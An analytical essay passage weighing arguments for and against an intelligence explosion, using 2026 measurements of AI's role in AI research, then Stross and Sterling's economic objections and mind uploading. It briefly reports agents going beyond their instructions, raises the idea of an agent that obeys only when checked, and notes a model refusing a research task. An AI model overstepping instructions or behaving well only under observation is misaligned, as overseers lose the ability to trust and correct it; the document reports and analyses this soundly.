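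Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He adds that transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Linear gains can be misleading, however, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading chess program in 2016. The gap looks modest, but the program would be expected to take 94% of the points in a match. Thorstad invites believers to propose a better measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth. A fair reply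 is that nobody has a measure both sides would accept, so the value of r depends partly on which one is chosen.

Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This limit rises as the part that cannot be sped up shrinks, reaching a hundred times when that part is 1% of the process.

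Thorstad's criticism of the philosophers who defend the hypothesis is harder to answer. Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, in which case intelligence and the ability to design intelligent machines are different things.

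In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom assumed that improvement becomes easier as a system becomes more capable. His reason was that computers had kept doubling in power under roughly constant effort, but the eighteenfold rise in semiconductor research contradicts the claim that effort was constant. Thorstad concludes that, in the arguments available when he wrote, neither philosopher had supplied the evidence that such a strong claim requires. He does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

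Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns directly. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, report historical estimates for three areas of AI research. Their measure differs from Ord's exponent, but 1 is again the threshold between fading and accelerating progress. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, the figure stayed in that range and no other obstacle arose, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

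These estimates are the best available answer to Naam and Thorstad on diminishing returns, but they rest on limited data and simple models. They also cover a period when the supply of computers for experiments was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on computing as mixed. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, software might improve very fast on existing machines. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, software alone cannot produce an explosion, and progress has to wait for new chips and data centres. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a few generations of demonstrated gains would not settle the question, because a larger improvement in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

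## What AI's part in AI research shows so far

Chan and colleagues drew their estimates from the history of AI research. In 2026 companies and outside evaluators also began to publish measurements of the research that AI systems do themselves. The results bear on three increasingly strong claims. The first is that AI contributes to AI research, and the second is that it speeds the research up. The third is that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups, so that progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. Ted Chiang and Ramez Naam could accept the first two claims and still deny the third, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

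### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

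OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total working time had been less than the humans'. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

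These figures leave little doubt that AI contributes to AI research. But very little of the agents' output at OpenAI was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

Code volume and running time are poor measures of speed. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies. If coding took 40% of a researcher's time and AI cut that to nothing, the researcher would work only 1.67 times as fast.

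Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are uncertain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had little confidence in an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

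### Designing experiments

As AI takes over the coding, more of the remaining work is deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean, a skill researchers call "research taste". If AI lacked this skill, the speed of human decisions would soon limit how much faster coding could accelerate research.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill separately from coding. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them, at least two for each problem. In a sample problem, which they wrote but did not use, the task is to select the best training text for a small language model from a large, unfiltered pool of web pages in nine languages. The model or expert described each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use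 up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using its computing time on average 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and the figure covers seven problems because the model refused to work on the eighth. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

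The trend matters more for Good's argument than the score of any one model. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, ignoring how much computing each attempt had used, and found that performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

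Both results can be true of the same models. If each doubling of computing time adds a fixed amount to the score, steady percentage growth in scores is equivalent to faster and faster growth in computing time. A laboratory short of computing power has good reason to care about efficiency, but a sceptic can fairly point out that the acceleration appears in only one of the two measures.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality by having an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions. Most tuned a standard method or combined published ones. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one processor may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

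The models had two weaknesses that matter for real research. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its results varied by chance, whereas the strongest experts measured that variation first and then ignored any improvement smaller than it. The models also relied on having an exact score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

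### Agents against 28 researchers

A second experiment let AI agents do all the research, from reading the literature to training the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days. They proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training, and posted the results for the other agents to build on. This is a small version, among AI agents, of the pooled learning that Chiang attributes to civilisations.

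For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In a fairer comparison, the agents started from a human idea in one set of 30 further runs and chose their own direction in another. The human ideas made no difference to the results. People had still chosen the faults and the tests, but given those, the agents did not seem to need expert advice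 on where to start.

Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. An earlier Anthropic experiment tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. According to Anthropic, the agents' work cost about $18,000. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

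### Choosing what to work on

In both experiments, people supplied the problem. An AI that ran a research programme would also have to choose problems, and no exact score exists for that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

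Sixty per cent of the 92 pairs is about 55, and tossing a coin would get 46 right on average. Nearly all the models scored so close to chance that the test could not reliably distinguish them from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the clearest cases. When researchers first judged the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only the comparisons where a researcher felt strongly and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so nobody knows whether the researchers preferred the better proposals.

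*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares AI agents' proposals with what researchers in the field went on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the work that later papers cited and 18% at matching the papers' ideas. They were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. This test too would penalise an agent for a good idea that nobody else had.

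Anthropic has some evidence that the gap is closing for smaller decisions. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The staff had deliberately selected moments when the human chose badly, so the figures show that models improved, but not that they have better judgement than people.

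Together, these tests show that AI matches or outperforms experts when someone else sets the problem and the scoring, but is probably worse than they are at choosing problems. Anthropic replies that skill at choosing problems may matter less than people think, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without that skill. But people would still choose the direction, and the pace would depend partly on how fast they could do it.

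### The tireless programmer

Chiang argues that a tireless programmer of average ability might never make a breakthrough. But the best AI systems are now better than average at well-defined tasks.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast.

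These studies of AI research give little evidence about originality, and a faster program is not a breakthrough. Chen and colleagues ran two further agents that could use a method only if another AI judged it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, another of the ten faults, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The agents could produce ideas that an AI judge considered more unusual when required to, but that doesn't show the ideas were important.

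The same experiment bears on Greg Egan's view that people could understand whatever a greater mind had to tell them. The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper before training to explain its method and the reasons for it. If the papers are clear enough, a person can follow any one of the methods, as Egan would expect. But the agents may still produce explanations faster than people can keep up with them.

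### Whether AI research has become faster

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

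METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it from there to 2 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Globaia, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

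The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falling to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers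 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

AI progress can also speed up without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of AI ability, found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code then, so something other than AI's own research work caused the speedup. Companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly the same time, but the timing does not prove that these models were the cause. Something similar could have contributed to the later acceleration. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic on tasks with clear answers, though by an uncertain amount, and the evidence for other companies is thinner.

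### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A doubling in the pace of research is consistent with both sides of the argument about self-improvement. A better tool, like Chiang's compiler, might double the pace once and then have no further effect. A self-sustaining process would double it again without more people or chips, which nobody has observed. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025, but its computing capacity had also grown significantly.

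Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their results would imply, using an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in software sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index increases the effective amount of research by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, which is too little, but they had left research taste out. On TasteVal, the models' efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points. That is equivalent to

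ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151,

or about 15% more useful experimental computing per point. With this added, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers.

The conclusion depends on AI directing every experiment and on no research money going to people. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that results from one processor apply to the huge clusters at the leading companies. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. To reject its conclusion, Naam and David Thorstad would have to dispute whether AI can take over the last human part of the work and whether its taste will keep improving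 at the recent rate.

A direct test would keep the staff and computers fixed while each generation of AI developed the next, and record how long each equal gain in ability took. If successive gains took 12, 9 and 7 months, progress would be accelerating by itself. If they took 12 months each, growth would be steady. If they took 12, 15 and 19 months, progress would be slowing because research was getting harder faster than AI was getting better at it, as Naam expects. The testers would need to choose the measure of ability in advance, since TasteVal's two measures gave different results. They would also need to test several generations, because a single fast one could come from a lucky discovery.

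No company is likely to freeze its supply of chips for years to run this experiment. An independent group could run it on a small cluster, but the results might not hold for large models. Companies could instead publish their staff numbers, computing power and gains in ability for each generation of models, and outside researchers could estimate how much of the progress came from the extra people and chips. METR saw such data at Anthropic, but it covered only one company and too few generations to settle the question.

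## The argument that nobody would want to build it

Charles Stross doubts that anyone would pay for the machine that starts the process, whereas Chiang and Naam doubt that machines could keep designing better machines. He gave his reasons in June 2011 in *Three arguments against the singularity*, a blog essay that CodeProject has reposted with some of his readers' comments. Readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to him on the assumption that he expected a Singularity soon, so he wrote the essay to explain his actual view, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

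In the long version, Stross is more cautious and admits that he cannot disprove a hard takeoff and can only guess how likely one is. His arguments concern AI, uploading, and the idea that people already live in a computer simulation. He rules none of these out, but he thinks it unwise to live on the assumption that they are coming in his lifetime.

### Useful machines

Vinge expected superintelligence to follow human-equivalent AI, so Stross tries to show that human-equivalent AI is unlikely. He argues that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and persisted through natural selection only because it helped people survive. Much of it is therefore useless to a machine, or to a company that has spent heavily on one and wants it to work. The company would like software that understands speech and can take a hint, but not software that sleeps 30% of the time, is lazy or emotionally unstable,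 or has motives of its own. Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go, his robot housekeeper to spend all day watching sport, or an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

Stross adds an ethical obstacle. If human life has value because people are conscious, anyone who creates conscious software may be creating something with rights. Switching it off might be murder, and breeding and discarding thousands of programs in the hope of evolving a conscious one might be genocide. He calls these questions "huge show-stoppers" and suggests that society might restrict such research, much as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

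This ethical obstacle adds less to the economic argument than it seems to, because it applies only to software that might be conscious. If buyers don't want conscious software, companies have no reason to make it, and the ethical questions don't arise.

Stross therefore expects machines to become increasingly attentive to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He predicts neither a hard takeoff nor a soft one, and thinks people would be at risk of disaster only if they harboured self-destructive impulses.

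Naam made a similar case on Stross's blog in 2014, claiming a "huge lack of incentive" to build sentient AI with a will of its own. He argued that sentience would bring no advantage to a company like Google, and that creating it might take decades of research, with no limit on the cost and no obvious product at the end. He asked who would want a car that might demand a raise or refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. Many people would like an AI secretary, he wrote, but it could be "all artifice", and he thought they would prefer that. He also expected investors and universities to avoid any project that might produce a program that asked for privacy or the vote.

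One of Stross's readers suggested another reason not to build a humanlike AI. If it has to grow up as a child does, somebody must spend 5 to 15 years raising it, and after five years new hardware may be so much better that it makes sense to start again. This has turned out to be a much smaller problem than it looked, because training a model takes months and copying it is easy.

### A self centred on the user

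The novelist Karl Schroeder suggested a way around the ethical problem. Stross describes it in the essay and used it in his novel *Rule 34* (2011). The idea starts from a theory that consciousness is a mechanism for modelling what happens inside a body, including the modelling itself. Most people's brains apply this mechanism to their own bodies, but some people with brain damage attach their sense of identity to an outside object, or believe that they are dead while knowing that their bodies still move.

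If the sense of self can be separated from the body like this, an engineer might be able to center an AI's sense of self on its user. The AI would then perceive the user's needs as its own and have no separate self to compete with them. Stross says such an AI might harm its user by accident, but would be no more likely to do so deliberately than people are to shoot themselves in the head. He thinks it would be no more likely to make itself more intelligent and acquire new motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away.

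Schroeder (2011) put the idea more broadly in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a guest post for Stross's blog that August. He wrote that "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and that values ultimately come from a creature's physical form. On this view, no amount of intelligence can be the main cause of change in the world, because intelligence does not give a creature anything to want. Schroeder offered this as an alternative future for planners to consider alongside the Singularity, and said that it could all be wrong and that finding out was not his job.

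An AI has no evolved body, but its training rewards some kinds of behaviour over others and could give it something like values. The comparison with a hand is also weaker than it looks, because a hand doesn't try to become stronger but its owner may well want it to be. If an AI treats its user's needs as its own and the user needs a cure for a disease, greater intelligence would help it find one. Some readers objected at the time that an AI doesn't have to care about itself to see the value of becoming smarter.

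In *Rule 34*, characters explain that research grants go to useful applications and that designers have made general-purpose AIs "project the seat of their identity onto you", but the result is not safe. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, describes the culprit as a spam filter that isn't self-aware in the usual sense but models people's weaknesses so well that it can manipulate unstable people into killing spammers and internet con artists. Farrell thinks manipulation this precise is unlikely in reality, and a plot proves nothing about real software. But it does illustrate how a machine with no ambitions of its own could still do great harm by carrying out a badly defined job, a danger the essay leaves out.

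A commenter on Farrell's review found it implausible that the filter would choose to model its identity on a psychopath. Schroeder's design has no obvious protection against this, because an AI that adopts its user's needs will adopt a psychopath's as readily as anyone else's. The designers could give the AI standards for refusing some users, but it would then have motives that did not come from its user, which the design was supposed to avoid.

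### Sterling's missing business model

Bruce Sterling had raised a blunter economic objection in a June 2004 talk. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he said that the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble because it had "no business model". He added that the world was still intelligible, although it was almost 2005, the earliest year in which the Singularity would not have surprised Vinge. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, he said, but water networks hadn't, and there was a shortage of water.

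Sterling also blamed the forecast on the undefined word "intelligence". Without a definition, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". The speed explosion really does end in a division by zero. In Yudkowsky's version, a smooth curve through the doublings gives a speed after *t* years of

4 / (4 − *t*)

times the starting speed. At four years the formula divides by zero.

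This is a good reason to distrust the infinite curve, but a weaker objection to forecasts about a specific, measurable ability, such as how much faster an AI can make a training program run.

Sterling's examples of earlier events that resembled a Singularity were the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. LSD had mostly disappeared by 2004, and the bomb had become one problem among many. The bomb is an awkward example for his argument that a Singularity needs a business model, because it didn't have one either. The United States government paid for it during a war, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first.

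Sterling joked about the subject, but he also said he worried about human cognition becoming industrialised, and he discussed how people might slow a runaway technology. One suggestion was a "Relinquishment Nobel", which would give scientific prestige to researchers who held back. If Singularities did happen, he expected several, on different schedules, and thought the people living through them would find most things banal.

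By 2013 Sterling was more dismissive. When the website Edge (2013) asked its contributors what people should be worried about, he answered that the Singularity was no more worrying than a landing of Martian tripods. Kurzweil had just taken an engineering job at Google, and Sterling argued that Google, as a commercial company, was not going to finance the end of the human era. He also wrote that self-aware machines were no closer than they had been in the 1960s, and that "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking" a Singularity.

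### Ability without consciousness

Stross had linked to Robin Hanson's doubts about self-improving AI, but in *Stross on Singularity*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson thought most thoughtful believers in a Singularity would agree that AI designed by hand would be helpful and free of human failings where possible. But that gives little indication of when such AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will happen in one place, or how fast the economy will then grow.

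Hanson suspected that Stross did not disagree much with the believers. In support, one of Hanson's readers pointed to a comment in which Stross said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". Stross was tired of enthusiasts who demanded to know how soon they could upload themselves.

The dispute depends on what "human-equivalent" means. The term could describe a machine that can do what people do, or one that also has feelings and a will like a person's. Stross's points about sleep, laziness and motives are reasons not to build the second kind. Good's argument requires only the first kind, because designing machines is one of the things people do.

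One reader who agreed with Stross described an ideal toolkit of programs that together could do any task a human could, without consciousness or ego. Designing AI is one of those tasks, so this toolkit might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, if one is possible at all.

Another reader mentioned the traditional reply to Stross, that consciousness might be necessary for something people do want, such as a machine that can understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess. The reader thought this increasingly unlikely, because programs had already done half of these things with "no consciousness required".

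The economic argument is weak whichever of these readers is right. If useful abilities require consciousness, companies will pay for it to get them, and if no ability requires it, companies can build a superintelligence without it. Stross's conclusion follows only if a machine needs consciousness to surpass people but does not need it for any lesser task that customers will pay for. Neither he nor Naam gives a reason to believe that. An effective ban on conscious software could still prevent superintelligence, but only if superintelligence needs consciousness.

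The evidence since then favours Naam's premise over his conclusion. He listed mathematical proof among the abilities that people once thought would require sentience. By the end of 2026, one AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and another had directed experiments more efficiently than human experts. Their developers built them without having to determine whether they would be conscious.

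Giving a machine a self might also be easier than Naam assumed. The novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker (2013), in *Charles Stross's RULE 34*, thinks it would be fairly easy once an effective AI existed. He would give the program a symbol for itself and let it follow that symbol through a running model of the world. The program would record the symbol's feelings about what happened, and then observe itself doing all this. Rucker took the idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. No agreed test exists for whether the result would be conscious or only behave as if it were. But if Rucker is right that the step is fairly easy, an enthusiast could add a self to a system that a company had built for commercial reasons.

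One of Stross's readers objected to any argument of the form "nobody will want to build an X", saying he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one the next day if they could. The objection is fair in principle, though most enthusiasts could not afford to build a leading AI system from scratch.

### Who paid for it

Sterling's critics replied that there was plenty of money in AI. George Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, cited a leading researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to real question-answering on the web would be worth about a trillion dollars. He also expected the American military to want machines that worked far faster than people, and doubted the Pentagon would let other countries get ahead. Scientists, he added, might build such machines first simply because they wanted to understand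 the mind. Dvorsky thought the idea of self-aware machines modelled on the brain had misled Sterling. He was concerned instead with the development of highly specialised systems that would eventually operate beyond human understanding and control.

Dvorsky ended by quoting the journalist Kevin Drum, who wrote that a Singularity, if it happened, would be "a natural evolution of AI" and would not need its own business model. This is the best reply to Sterling. A company can want a model slightly better than its competitor's without wanting a Singularity. If each improvement pays for itself, the series can go ahead without anyone paying for the final result. Vinge had made the same point about automation in 1993.

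Google proved a particularly poor example because in January 2014, a year after Sterling's answer, it bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Naam published his claim about incentives the following month. Later ventures put superintelligence in their names. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

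Investors have since put far more into AI than Dvorsky's estimate suggested. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, the largest such sale on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

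Investors can be wrong, and some feared a bubble. Even if Anthropic's valuation is right, it mostly reflects what investors expect customers to pay for useful work, such as writing software. That is strong evidence against Sterling's claim that there was no business in this direction, but it is no evidence against Stross's claim that customers want obedient tools, because Anthropic sells such tools.

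OpenAI's leaders, however, openly discuss building something that is much more than a tool. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman reasoned that people might be unable to control even an AI with exactly the right aims if it was vastly beyond human understanding.

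They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. But in the same post, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, they also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal would be pointless if no laboratory intended to approach the limits.

On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore reports that Amodei was worried that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

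Sterling could point out that these companies do not want the sudden end of the human era he mocked. But they fear it and are building more capable AI anyway. Competition probably explains much of this, since a company that stops alone loses its position to its rivals. Stross thought that disaster would require self-destructive impulses, but a group of companies can endanger everyone without any of them having one.

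Ethical concern for the machines, the subject of Stross's show-stoppers, has not been the obstacle that he and Naam expected. Amodei said his delay was mainly due to the new model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. Altman and Brockman were concerned with human control. Both announcements were chiefly about protecting people from AI.

### How obedient the machines are

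Stross's "serving hand" describes well what AI companies try to sell. Their agents write code, search for information and run experiments because someone tells them to. His forecast was less accurate about how reliably agents would follow instructions.

In 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. Sometimes an agent treated a routine instruction as permission to do something nobody had asked for. OpenAI thought some of this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

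These cases show that leaving out humanlike desires isn't enough to make a machine obedient. They aren't evidence that the agents were conscious or wanted to be free. The agents were usually trying to finish a job, which makes them more like the spam filter in *Rule 34* than a car that asks for a raise.

Stross assumed that engineers would choose which human traits to include in an AI. That would be reasonable if they wrote its behaviour line by line. Today's models learn from human writing and from training that rewards successful results, so their developers cannot simply leave a trait out. Some unwanted behaviour may also be hard to separate from behaviour that customers value. For example, an agent that is good at finding ways around obstacles may also find a way around a restriction.

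Buyers don't want complete obedience either. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, yet its maker is worth more than a trillion dollars. Most people would be glad to have a car that refused to drive into a crowd, even though, as Naam says, one that refused to enter certain neighbourhoods would annoy its owner. An AI built to Schroeder's design would have no reason to refuse a user who wanted to drive into a crowd.

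Companies have a strong reason to correct agents that overstep, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for software that does things they have forbidden. But this pressure works only on faults that somebody notices, so an agent that followed its instructions whenever anyone was checking would sell just as well as one that always followed them.

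## The argument against uploading minds and leaving Earth

Stross's doubts about motives do not apply to uploading. An uploaded person would have a will of her own from the start, and people who want to go on living would pay to be uploaded even if it gave nobody an obedient worker. One of his readers raised this in the comments on CodeProject, arguing that if uploading works and computers keep getting faster, people with ordinary human motives could think far faster than anyone does now. Stross doubted that the speedup would continue, because the signal paths on a chip were already only a handful of atoms wide. Chips have improved greatly since 2011, so the case against uploading has to rest on other objections.

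Critics of uploading, and of the related hope that people will settle other star systems, call these things impossible, far off, undesirable or likely to tear society apart. Each objection needs its own answer, because proof that uploading will work one day would not help a seventy-year-old who may not live to see it, and would alarm anyone who expects uploading to start a war.

### What an upload requires

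Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe work that falls into four steps:

1. Researchers record the living brain at work, to learn how its neurons behave.
2. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
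3. They build a computer model with the same connections and adjust it until it reproduces the recordings.
4. They connect the model to a robot, or to a simulated body and surroundings, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

The second step destroys the brain, so with present methods nobody could upload and also carry on as before.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original by any means, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. People who hope to survive by uploading need an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

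### Whether it is possible

In *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history* (e-flux Conversations), Robinson calls uploading "a very bad misrepresentation of what we know about brains", but he does not say which finding it misrepresents. If he means that neuroscientists have no idea how to copy a mind, he is roughly right, but that is a reason to think uploading is far off. To show that it is impossible, he would need to explain why a copy would fail no matter how detailed it was.

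Stross writes that uploading is "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist", someone who thinks the mind is separate from the body. Egan also accepts that it could work. Most specialists agree with the underlying principle that a computer could have subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts estimated the chance that this is possible in principle. Their median answer was 90% and the most common was 100%. These estimates are only opinion, and a conscious computer need not be a continuation of any particular person.

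It is unclear whether you would survive uploading or merely leave a copy behind. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes an imaginary procedure with no obvious moment of death. As parts of an ageing brain fail, surgeons replace them one at a time with electronic equivalents until nothing biological remains, and the person keeps thinking throughout. This makes survival easier to believe in, but nobody knows how to do it, and it is very different from slicing up a dead brain.

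Asking an upload whether it had survived would not settle the question. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for later revival, pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition still be enthusiastic. It would say it had survived whether or not it had. Egan suspects that some questions of this kind have no answer. He told Blackford about a man who lost his memory at 37, and agreed with the philosopher Mary Warnock that there is no right answer to whether the man was still the same person. That may be true of uploads too, which would not reassure someone deciding whether to become one.

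### How far off it is

Egan has long thought that scanning a brain would be harder than building a computer fast enough to run the copy. In 1998 he told Marisa O'Keeffe that a scan would have to find trillions of connections and measure the strength of each, and perhaps record which genes were active in every cell. He thought this might not be possible until fifty years after computers became powerful enough, and he did not expect to live to see it.

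Researchers have since mapped some small brains completely.

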